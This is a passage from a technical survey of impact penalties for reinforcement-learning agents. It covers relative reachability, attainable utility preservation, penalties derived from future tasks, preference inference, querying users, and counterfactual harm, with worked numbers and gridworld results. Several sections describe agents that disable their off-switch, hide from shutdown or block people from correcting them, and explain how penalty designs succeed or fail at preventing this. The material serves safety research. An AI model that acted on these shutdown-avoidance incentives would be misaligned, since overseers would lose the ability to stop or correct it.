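The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, but it levels off. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty whether the room contains one vase or a thousand, while breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore almost the same as for breaking ten.

This can make the agent's behaviour all-or-nothing. Suppose that λ = 1 and that each vase the agent breaks adds 0.01 to its task utility. In a room with 50 vases, breaking all of them would add 0.5 and incur a penalty of almost 1, so the agent breaks none. With 200 vases, breaking all of them would add 2 and the penalty would still be at most 1, so the agent breaks every one. The limit on total damage described earlier doesn't apply here, because it required a penalty without a cap and relative reachability can never exceed 1.

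Equal weights also make the penalty depend on how finely the designer describes each object. A vase is either intact or broken, so the agent loses half the states when it breaks the vase. If a dial with 100 settings jams for good, the agent loses 99% of the states, and the penalty is nearly twice as large. If the designer had recorded only whether the dial was on or off, the agent would lose half the states, and the penalty would be the same as for the vase.

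### Giving some states more weight

Krakovna and colleagues recognised that people value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggested replacing the equal share 1/|S| with a separate weight w_s for each state, which the agent could learn from human feedback. (These weights are separate from λ.)

The penalty depends heavily on how people assign weights to states. Suppose they put all the weight on the state they like best, with every vase intact. The first broken vase then adds 1 to the penalty and the rest add nothing, which is the original fault of unreachability. To make every vase count equally, the designer could instead put a weight of 1/n on each of the n states in which exactly one vase is intact. Breaking a vase makes one of these states unreachable, the one in which only that vase is intact, so breaking k vases gives a penalty of k/n. This removes the saturation,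 but few people would choose these weights by asking which states they value, since nearly every vase in these states is broken.

Weights also bring back a problem that a general penalty was meant to avoid. According to Arbital, deciding which variables are important is itself a complicated judgement about values. Schimpf and Fluri objected in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that people can assign well-calibrated values to only a small subset of the practically infinite number of states. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that deviation measures need some notion of value, because a penalty on the size of a change does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

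Naiff and Goel were more hopeful that people could teach an agent what counts as a large change, because people who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is important. They wrote that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about importance, the agent could use the highest estimate anyone gives. This seems plausible for invasions, but it would make the agent very cautious about smaller things, since almost any change is important to somebody.

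Reachability also leaves out the reward an agent loses on the way to a state. Krakovna and colleagues noted that discounting accounts only for the time the agent needs to get there, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if taking that step loses a lot of reward. They suggested adding a term for this loss.

### The cost of checking every state

Computing relative reachability requires estimating how reachable every state is from every other state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the computation needed to do this naively grows with the square of the number of states. Ten vases, each either intact or broken, have 1,024 combinations and about a million pairs of combinations, while twenty vases have about a million combinations and a trillion pairs, before counting the agent's positions.

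In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent build a table of reachability as it explored. At first, the table listed every state as unreachable from every other. Whenever the agent moved from one state to another, it updated all the routes that could use that move. This method assumes that the same action always has the same result. It also fails to penalize the agent for cutting off access to a state it has not yet learned to reach.

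Schimpf and Fluri objected to this need for a warm-up period. If the agent learns in the real world, it may cause serious side effects before its penalty works properly. If it learns in a simulation, what it learns may not apply in the real world. They also pointed out that the method requires the agent to observe the complete state of its environment, which is rarely possible outside games.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. For large environments, they proposed a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. If δ is the distance between the state the agent reaches and the one it was aiming for, the credit is e^(−δ), which is 1 for an exact match and about 0.37 at a distance of 1. Partial credit is sensible when the agent will never restore every detail, but it requires the designer to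 define a distance between states. Leike and colleagues had warned earlier that penalties based on such distances are likely to be sensitive to the choice of variables.

Their other suggestion was to check only a representative sample of states. Later researchers mostly followed this approach. Lindner and colleagues observed that practical versions of attainable utility test the agent's ability to reach certain states, which amounts to sampling from relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cited relative reachability as earlier work but built its method on attainable utility, which lets the designer choose goals other than reaching a particular state.

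## Measuring change in the goals that can still be achieved

If a factory robot breaks a machine that makes ten kinds of widget, the number of states the robot can no longer reach depends on how the designer described the machine. But under any description, every plan that involves making widgets has become harder. A drop in **attainable utility**, the most an agent could achieve on a given goal from its current state, measures this kind of loss, whether or not anyone has given the agent that goal.

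**Attainable utility preservation** (AUP) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of goals other than its task. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed it on the forum LessWrong in 2018, and he and colleagues published a version for Markov decision processes the following year. They started from the fact that designers often correct a reward function after seeing what the agent does. This works if a robot has gone to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot has broken a machine. The machine was useful for many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows yet what that is.

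### From auxiliary goals to a penalty

The designer supplies several **auxiliary reward functions**, which are goals the agent does not pursue and uses only to measure its impact. As it explores, the agent learns a Q-value for every action under each of these goals. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, it updates its estimate for goal i:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

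Here rᵢ is the auxiliary reward, the max picks the best next action a′, and α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the old estimate is 7, the auxiliary reward is 0.5, the best next action is worth 8 and γ is 0.9. The new evidence is 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, so with α = 0.5 the estimate rises to 7.35. The agent can make this update for every goal after every step, so it doesn't need to pursue any of them.

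To judge an action, the agent compares its Q-values with those of the no-op, written ∅, and adds up the absolute differences:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

It then divides by a scale term, multiplies by λ and subtracts the result from the task reward r:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor clean and making widgets. It is considering a route that would bring it closer to the widget machine but make it spill some paint.

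| Auxiliary goal | Value of doing nothing | Value of acting | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Widgets | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | | 5 |

The penalty is 5 and the scale is 16, so at λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 5/16, or about 0.21. If we ignore later penalties, the route is worth taking only when it earns at least 0.21 more task reward than waiting. The absolute values stop the gain in widget-making from cancelling part of the damage to the floor.

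The formula includes a scale term because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If the designer doubles every auxiliary reward, the penalty and the scale both double and the charge stays the same. But adding a constant to every reward does change the charge. If all four values in the table rise by 10, the penalty is still 5 but the scale is 36, and the charge drops to 0.09. Turner and colleagues proposed dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids this problem.

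The penalty changes while the agent is still learning its auxiliary Q-values, so it is not obvious that learning converges. Turner and colleagues proved that it converges with probability 1 if the environment is finite and the agent explores enough and reduces α at a suitable rate.

### How relative reachability fits in

Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of one formula, which they called a value-difference measure:

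d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

As before, s is the present state and s′ is the baseline. The sum runs over things x that may have value. Vₓ is how much of x the agent can get from a state, wₓ is a weight, and f determines which differences count. For relative reachability, x is a state, Vₓ is how reachable that state is, and f keeps losses and replaces gains with zero. For attainable utility, x is an auxiliary reward function, Vₓ is the most the agent can achieve on it, and f takes the absolute value. In both cases the weights are equal and add up to 1.

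The reachability measure is almost a special case of the attainable utility measure. Suppose the designer uses one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Each goal's attainable utility is then the discounted reachability of its state, provided the agent can collect the reward only once. If the agent could stay in the state and collect 1 on every step, the goal would be worth 10 at γ = 0.9, whereas reachability is never more than 1. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in their relative reachability agent by capping the Q-values at 1.

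Auxiliary goals let the designer specify what matters without weighting every state. If the goals are about vases and clean floors, a dial that jams permanently adds nothing to the penalty, however many settings it had. This is an advantage when the dial is unimportant, but if it controls the sprinklers, the penalty leaves out a serious harm.

### Whether gains should count

A designer can choose the function f separately from the rest of the formula, and can make it penalise only losses of attainable utility or gains as well. In the paint example, counting only losses would reduce the penalty from 0.21 to about 0.13. Counting gains seems odd, since nobody minds if the robot becomes better at making widgets. One reader of TurnTrout's post asked why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it.

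Turner and colleagues answered that people must also stay able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent expects somebody to switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory, it can keep pursuing every auxiliary goal, whereas after a shutdown it could pursue none. Hiding therefore raises its attainable utility compared with the no-op. A penalty on losses alone doesn't count this increase, while a penalty on all changes penalizes hiding heavily. In a later review of his 2018 post, TurnTrout argued more broadly that unless an agent has an "evil" utility function, its only apparent incentive to hurt people is to become better able to achieve its own goals.

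Useful work often makes many goals easier to achieve. A robot that repairs a broken lift in the factory improves its prospects on almost every goal, and if the penalty uses absolute differences, the robot incurs the same penalty as it would for an equal amount of damage. Krakovna objected in a comment on the 2018 post that counting gains could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. She added that an off-switch might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or just an obstacle, which it should remove. An agent that knows only how its abilities will change can't tell which it is.

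Another commenter doubted that an AUP agent would do anything useful, and pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 for everything would satisfy all but one of the criteria TurnTrout had set for an impact measure. Task utility in that version could not exceed 1, so an agent with this penalty would never find anything worth doing.

I would count gains only where the main worry is that the agent will escape control.

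 A robot that can only move boxes has little control to gain, so counting its gains would mostly discourage it from making repairs.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, and in another it bumps into a person pacing back and forth. A third lets the agent disable its off-switch. The other two are the vase on a conveyor belt, which tests for offsetting, and the pallet on its way to a person, which tests for interference.

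The agent gets 1 point for completing its task and a 2-point penalty, which it does not observe, for causing the side effect. By default, it has 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every state and contains no information about crates or people. The agent learns the Q-values for these goals over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000 and choosing a random action a fifth of the time after that.

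The simplest version is *model-free*, so the agent learns only from experience and can't simulate the future. Turner and colleagues averaged this agent's performance over 50 trials. The other AUP agents in the table use the same learned Q-values but plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They compute their penalties by comparing inaction rollouts, and each variant changes one design choice.

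| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Model-free AUP | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
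| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

AUP did better than relative reachability here, but not necessarily because auxiliary goals are a better measure than reachable states. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and AUP failed the same tests with the corresponding design choices. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) stated this more firmly, but its argument still rested on the results for the other variants.

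The results also depended on γ and λ. With a low γ, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even walking incurs a large penalty. The best γ in the crate world was about 0.996. When γ was closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary values. When λ was too small, the agent began to push the crate into the corner again.

λ also has a limit at 1 because of how the episodes end. When the agent reaches the goal square, the episode ends and every auxiliary value drops to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. At λ = 0.67 it still gains 0.33, but above 1 it never finishes.

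### What happened with the off-switch

In the off-switch world, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. The designers want the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it can't reach its goal in two steps and so has to give up the task reward.

The model-free agent disabled the switch because it looked only one step ahead. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly affects its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with a single auxiliary goal that rewards the agent for staying on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) and waiting is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 250 and 249 at γ = 0.996. The penalty is therefore 1, which at λ = 0.67 reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.003 after scaling.

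Inaction rollouts show the effect of disabling the off-switch by comparing two futures. In one, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start and gets switched off. Its attainable utility is high in the first future and zero in the second, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own agents in the same world. The table compares the two groups' results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

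| Baseline | Changes that count | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | All | Disables the switch | Leaves it alone |
| Starting state | Losses only | Not tested | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction since the start | All | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction since the start | Losses only | Disables the switch | Disables the switch |
| Stepwise inaction | All | Leaves it alone | Not tested |
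| Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Disables the switch | Not tested |

Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, and this one was not deterministic. The forum post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* summarised both papers. It called the overall agreement encouraging and noted the starting-state baseline as an exception.

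The two groups explained their starting-state results differently. Krakovna and colleagues thought their agents probably left the switch alone because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues thought their agent disabled the switch because of the same problem with delayed effects that had caused the model-free agent to fail. At the start, the agent can still disable the switch, so its auxiliary values are already high and disabling the switch barely changes them. The weights may also have contributed to the different results. Turner's starting-state agent did leave the switch alone when λ was above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues had tried weights far above that.

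Counting gains does not guarantee that an agent will accept being stopped. Krakovna and colleagues reported that their pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the result depends partly on how the designer represents a shutdown. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does not rely on the impact penalty to make an agent accept shutdown. Its utility function has five separate parts, one of which is an extension of AUP, while two others handle deference to people and access to the off-switch.

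### Why random goals might stand in for human ones

The most surprising result of the 2019 experiments was that five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. Turner and colleagues argued that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects", so they concluded that attainable utilities must be correlated. For example, going on a hike makes it harder to get to the airport quickly, whatever one's reason for going there.

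*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggested that an agent that preserves its optimal value for a wide range of goals may avoid lowering its optimal value for the true goal. This follow-up used a single auxiliary goal in a much larger game, but that goal did not simply assign a random number to every state.

A calculation with the breakable vases shows why random numbers may not be enough in larger worlds. Suppose a patient agent can choose any reachable arrangement of vases and keep it, and a random goal gives each arrangement a value between 0 and 1. The best of m reachable arrangements is then worth m/(m + 1) on average. Breaking one of ten intact vases reduces m from 1,024 to 512, but the average only falls from 0.999 to 0.998. The remaining half almost always includes an arrangement nearly as good as the best of the original 1,024.

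With the stepwise baseline, the scaled penalty for the first vase is therefore about 0.001. For the tenth it is 0.25, because the number of arrangements falls from two to one. Relative reachability has the opposite pattern and penalises the first vase most. This calculation is not in the papers, and it ignores discounting and the agent's own position. People who own ten vases would presumably object to losing any of them, but a penalty based on random goals reflects that objection only when few good alternatives remain.

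Goals related to the agent's work should be more sensitive. Turner and colleagues suggested training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the Q-values it learned for each task. When it later received a more ambitious task, it would incur penalties for disturbing vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment. The designer would have to choose useful training tasks but wouldn't have to list the ways the agent could interfere with them.

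The chosen goals can still fail to cover some harms. A commenter on TurnTrout's post imagined an action that leads to all humans dying and being replaced by robots that behave just as the humans would have. If the auxiliary goals refer only to human behaviour, the penalty may not change. Another commenter asked about a plan that serves the agent's own goal very well and doesn't affect its ability to achieve any auxiliary goal, but is still bad for people.

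AUP's penalty concerns the agent's own ability to optimise the auxiliary rewards, as *Be Considerate* (2021) noted, and this may differ from what people can achieve. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) drew a similar contrast for groups of AI agents, where the options to preserve are a supervisor's opportunities to intervene.

In the gym example, suppose the assistant's auxiliary goals were to book other classes for Andrew. Removing the stranger from the waitlist would leave all of these goals as achievable as before, so the penalty would be zero. Adding a goal of keeping that stranger on the list would produce a penalty, because the assistant could not restore the place. But the designer would have to think of that goal beforehand, just as they would have to think of a rule against such cancellations.

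## Deriving the penalty from uncertainty about what people want

Krakovna told AXRP that her original case for relative reachability was "a bit ad hoc". She had an intuition about what impact is, wrote down a formula that fitted it, and checked the results in test worlds. Another approach starts by asking why side effects are bad. One answer is that the assigned task is only part of what people want, and the agent doesn't know the rest. A side effect is bad because it lowers what the agent can later achieve on the true objective, as when it breaks a vase that somebody may want to put flowers in.

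If this answer is right, designers may be able to derive a penalty, instead of inventing one, from the agent's uncertainty, and perhaps derive the penalty's weight the same way.

### Tasks that may come later

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues supposed that the agent will receive a second, unknown task in the same environment. Nobody resets the environment in between, so whatever the agent broke during the first task stays broken. The agent earns an auxiliary reward for being able to do the second task:

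r_aux(s) = λ D(s) Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that future task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could get on that task starting from state s. Each future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state, so Vᵢ(s) is that state's discounted reachability from s, which is γ^N if the state is N steps away. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. Rewarding the agent for staying able to do future tasks has much the same effect as penalising it for losing that ability.

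On its own, this reward leads to interference. For example, a world could have two states, one in which a dish of sushi is uneaten and one in which a person has eaten it. Half of the possible future tasks need the sushi and half need it gone, and γ is 0.9. While the sushi is uneaten, the agent could do the first kind of task at once and the second kind one step later, so its average over the tasks is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Once the person has eaten, the average is 0.5, so the agent gains by keeping the sushi from the person. Krakovna and colleagues derived a condition for such a world, which implies that the agent would interfere whenever more than about 9% of future tasks need the sushi.

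To remove this incentive, they added an imaginary reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for as long as the real agent has been working. Both agents then start on the same future task, and the real agent receives the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the two agents need N and N′ steps, the task is worth γ^max(N, N′).

The reference agent let the person eat the sushi, so it can never complete a task that needs it, and the real agent can no longer earn any reward for such tasks. For the other tasks, the reference agent is already at the goal, while an agent that saved the sushi needs one more step. Saving the sushi is now worth 0.45 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. In general, the real agent can't collect a future reward sooner than the reference agent reaches the goal, so no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.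 The proof covers only deterministic environments.

In such environments, the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. Krakovna found it reassuring that the derivation led back to her earlier measure, but the derived penalty also shares that measure's faults. When all goal states are equally likely, breaking a tenth vase still adds almost nothing to the loss.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in the sushi, vase and box worlds, and in two new worlds where boxes stand in the agent's way as it collects coins. Collected coins disappear, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. The approximate agents used a small neural network to estimate how well they could do on each future task.

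| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

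The agent with the reversibility reward lost that reward as soon as it took a coin, so it had no reason to be careful with the boxes afterwards. The exact future-task agent went around the boxes, but the exact method ran out of memory with only three boxes and three coins. At that size, the approximate agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

Krakovna told AXRP that breaking the vase would not matter in a throwaway environment, where there is nothing left to do afterwards. That seems right for an empty room, but not if the vase belongs to somebody who will never ask the robot for anything. In the gym example, a penalty based only on future tasks involving Andrew's bookings would miss the stranger's lost place, as the penalty did when the auxiliary goals were limited in the same way. Spreading the tasks uniformly over every possible waitlist would include that loss, but it would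 also penalize changes to arrangements that nobody cares about.

### When the agent learns its true objective late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes the same situation as a game between a person and an agent. The person knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only how likely each candidate is. At a random time the person reveals the true function, and until then the agent can't learn anything about it. The agent is like a taxi driver without a passenger, who does better to wait where many different trips could begin.

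Suppose the person reveals the true reward with the same probability p at every step. Turner and colleagues proved that, until then, the agent does best by maximising

(1 − p) E[r(s)] + p E[Vᵣ(s)]

at a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here r is a possible true reward function, Vᵣ(s) is the agent's attainable utility on it from state s, and E averages over all the candidates. With probability 1 − p the agent spends another step without knowing its objective and gets the average reward. With probability p it learns the objective and can do as well as possible from where it stands. Because p never changes, the agent faces the same problem at every step, and designers can solve it as an ordinary Markov decision process. Problems with hidden information are generally much harder.

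To see the penalty in this expression, divide it by 1 − p and subtract the attainable utility of the state s′ in which the agent would be if it had followed a baseline policy from the start:

E[r(s)] − [p/(1 − p)] E[Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)]

This has the form u − λR. The expected reward replaces the task utility u, the penalty R is the expected loss of attainable utility, and the weight is λ = p/(1 − p).

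| p | Average wait for the true objective | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 steps | 9 |

The sooner the agent expects to learn its objective, the more it should care about keeping its options open, because it will spend less time acting on a guess. If it never learns its objective, it can do no better than maximise the average reward. Even a small λ can have a large effect, because attainable utility adds up rewards over time. Damage that reduces reward by 1 per step forever lowers attainable utility by 10 at γ = 0.9, so with λ = 0.11 the penalty is 1.1 for every step the damage lasts.

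This penalty differs from attainable utility preservation in two ways. The agent can't influence the baseline term, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect what it does. The penalty also has no absolute value, so the agent gains whenever it becomes better able to pursue the candidate objectives. Turner and colleagues warned that this can be dangerous when people share the environment, because to keep pursuing its present objective, the agent may stop them from correcting it. It may also wander too far away for anyone to reach easily.

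The game can't represent the first danger, because the agent's actions don't affect when the revelation happens. An agent that could delay the revelation would face a different problem, which the theorem doesn't cover. So the derivation explains why an agent should preserve options, but it doesn't replace the earlier arguments for penalising gains in power or for filtering out interference. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and said that choosing the baseline and which changes to count was "more of an art than a science".

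### Scores on objectives the agent never saw

The game can also be used to grade agents. Turner and colleagues let an agent act for ten steps, gave it a new objective, and scored it by adding what it had already earned on that objective to the most it could still earn. They used the crate and person worlds from the 2019 experiments to compare an agent using attainable utility preservation with one that had no penalty.

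On 1,000 random objectives in the crate world, the agent with the penalty scored higher on 780, with a median advantage of 10.27. In the person world it scored higher on only 493, with a median advantage of −0.03. Turner and colleagues did not know why the results differed between the two worlds. The mean advantage was higher than the median in both worlds (15.59 and 1.22), because the agent with the penalty did far better on some objectives.

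They also tried the intended objective, which rewards reaching the goal and punishes the side effect. The agent with the penalty scored 472 points higher in the crate world and 495 higher in the person world. On the exact opposite objective, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. Designers have a lot of room for error when an agent can serve either an objective or its opposite.

The large leads are weak evidence, since Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed the penalty to pass these tests. The random objectives were also a favourable test, because they came from the same distribution as the agent's auxiliary goals, yet the result in the person world was still no better than chance. In an extra experiment, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the penalty. The formula as written should then reward the agent for losing options, but the agent behaved exactly as before,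 so these two worlds can't show which form of the penalty is better.

### Reading preferences from the room

The agent in the game knows nothing about its true objective until somebody reveals it, but real surroundings often contain hints. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives. If Alice has been walking near a fragile vase and it is still intact, she probably took care not to break it. Suppose she had a 70% chance of breaking it if she didn't care about it and a 1% chance if she did. An intact vase is then 3.3 times as likely if she cared (0.99/0.3).

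Their algorithm does this for many features at once. It considers every way in which Alice could have produced the present state, assuming that she usually picks the better action, and looks for the reward function that makes this state most likely. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of that reward and the one it was assigned.

In one test, a toy train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery, and the supply of batteries is never replenished. The robot's assigned reward depends only on a purple door. An agent with a relative reachability penalty let the train stop, because using up a battery is irreversible. Shah and colleagues' agent saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, concluded that Alice wanted it to run, and put in the other battery. In another test, with no assigned reward, it found two apples in a basket and continued harvesting. This may be unwelcome,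 since a robot could pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether she cared about it or not, so the agent learned nothing from finding it intact and broke it, while relative reachability protected it. When the agent did not know where Alice had started, it considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase, and avoided breaking it. Shah and colleagues noted that the method would also fail to infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there regardless of what people do.

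The gym waitlist may be a similar case. If members had known they could cancel each other's places and hadn't, the intact list would be evidence that they thought it wrong to do so. It would not be evidence of this if nobody had noticed the flaw, just as with the faraway vase.

Shah and colleagues gave their agent a full model of how its world works and a hand-written list of features. Krakovna and colleagues objected that such a list increases the designer's work, which a general penalty was meant to reduce.

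### Asking first

An agent could also ask its user which side effects are acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, gave the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch, with boxes, doors and a carpet around it. The robot may change only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change, but it can ask about others. It chooses the question that minimizes its worst-case regret, where regret is how much better it could have done if it had known all the answers.

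Suppose the robot has a permitted route and can ask the user about only one possible shortcut. Moving a box would save six steps, and dirtying the carpet would save two. If it asks about the box, the worst outcome is that the user says no and the carpet would have been fine, which loses two steps. If it asks about the carpet, it may miss the chance to save six, so it should ask about the box.

This approach assumes the robot already knows one safe way to do its task. Zhang, Durfee and Singh dropped that assumption in a 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, and looked for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe policy or prove that none exists. Lindner and colleagues suggested combining questions with an impact penalty. A high penalty would then prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback, instead of just lowering its reward.

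The gym assistant would have had to ask Andrew before it tried the cancellation, which might have been enough, but only if he had refused. In these methods the user gives permission, and the user may be happy to approve a side effect that falls on a stranger.

Inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the stated reward as evidence of what people want. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the agent considers other reward functions that are consistent with the stated one in the training environment, and is cautious where they differ. If it encounters a vase for the first time, some of these functions may penalize breaking it, so the agent goes around it. Leike and colleagues called the early results on toy problems promising. The weakness is that the agent avoids beneficial new situations along with harmful ones.

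### Whether an impact measure can ignore values

These methods learn what people value, whereas a general penalty was supposed to work without that knowledge. Filan asked Krakovna how a value-neutral measure could distinguish a butterfly that changes next year's weather from an AI that steers a hurricane into a city. She replied that a measure probably can't be both value-neutral and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. She also recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if somebody needed that particular water.

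Lindner and colleagues made a similar argument about a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. Suppose two reactions give the same output, but one releases a tonne of poison and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. The poisonous reaction scores higher than the other at every positive λ, and if λ is high enough, shutting the plant down scores best. The penalty would also discourage removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if the plant found a free way to do it.

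If the measure has to include human values anyway, the agent might as well learn all of them and drop the penalty. Krakovna had already asked, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), whether agents could just learn to avoid side effects from human feedback.

The objection is correct for an agent with a perfect model of human values. The delayed-specification game then has only one candidate reward function, so the agent learns nothing when the reward is revealed and should simply maximise it from the start. An agent with an imperfect model would not need a separate penalty either if it knew how uncertain it was and could calculate the consequences, because its uncertainty would make it cautious. The penalty is useful when the agent is confident in a wrong model. An agent that is certain nobody cares about vases has no reason of its own to be careful with them, but relative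 reachability would still penalise it for breaking one.

Krakovna replied that a separate penalty makes the reward function easier to interpret, because people can see which part is meant to keep the agent's impact low, though she said she was not very certain about this. She also thought the measure might need only a coarse description of the world, one that distinguishes a red vase from a green one if people care about the colour but ignores the positions of molecules. That would require some knowledge of human values, but much less than a complete model of them.

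In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also doubted that human feedback would be enough. How well an agent learns to avoid side effects depends on the variety of situations in which people correct it and on how well it generalises from them. They suggested using a penalty as the agent's starting assumption, which feedback could then refine. This seems the most practical answer to the objection, since the penalty can matter less as the agent learns more.

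Turner added in his thesis that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it, because it has a different objective. That is a good reason not to rely on a model of human values alone, but impact penalties have the same problem. Turner and colleagues admitted in 2022 that having a formula for the right trade-off doesn't mean anyone knows how to train an AI to follow it.

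## Penalising harm to particular people

The penalties described so far measure changes in the world or in what the agent can still do, so they can miss a harm such as the stranger losing their place on the gym waitlist. A penalty on harm instead compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had acted differently.

### Worse off than otherwise

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the **counterfactual comparative account** as the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the action not taken place. The definition has well-known counterexamples. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who found them so damaging that he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble"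 and wanted to replace it with other notions.

One problem is pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so on this account Alice did not harm him. A penalty based on this account would not apply when an agent took something that somebody else was about to take.

The account also fails to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, so under this account she has harmed him. An agent would then incur a penalty for every present it did not give.

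Whether a failure to benefit someone seems harmful depends on what people expect. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip, which looks like harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The action and its effect on the waiter's income are the same in both places. Any formula for harm therefore needs a default to compare with, and that default can't be determined from the facts of the case.

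### Turning the comparison into a number

Richens and colleagues base their measure on a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from its causes and from unobserved background factors. A patient's outcome, for example, might depend on the treatment and on a hidden allergy. The allergy stays the same whichever treatment the doctor chooses, so we can use the model to estimate what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

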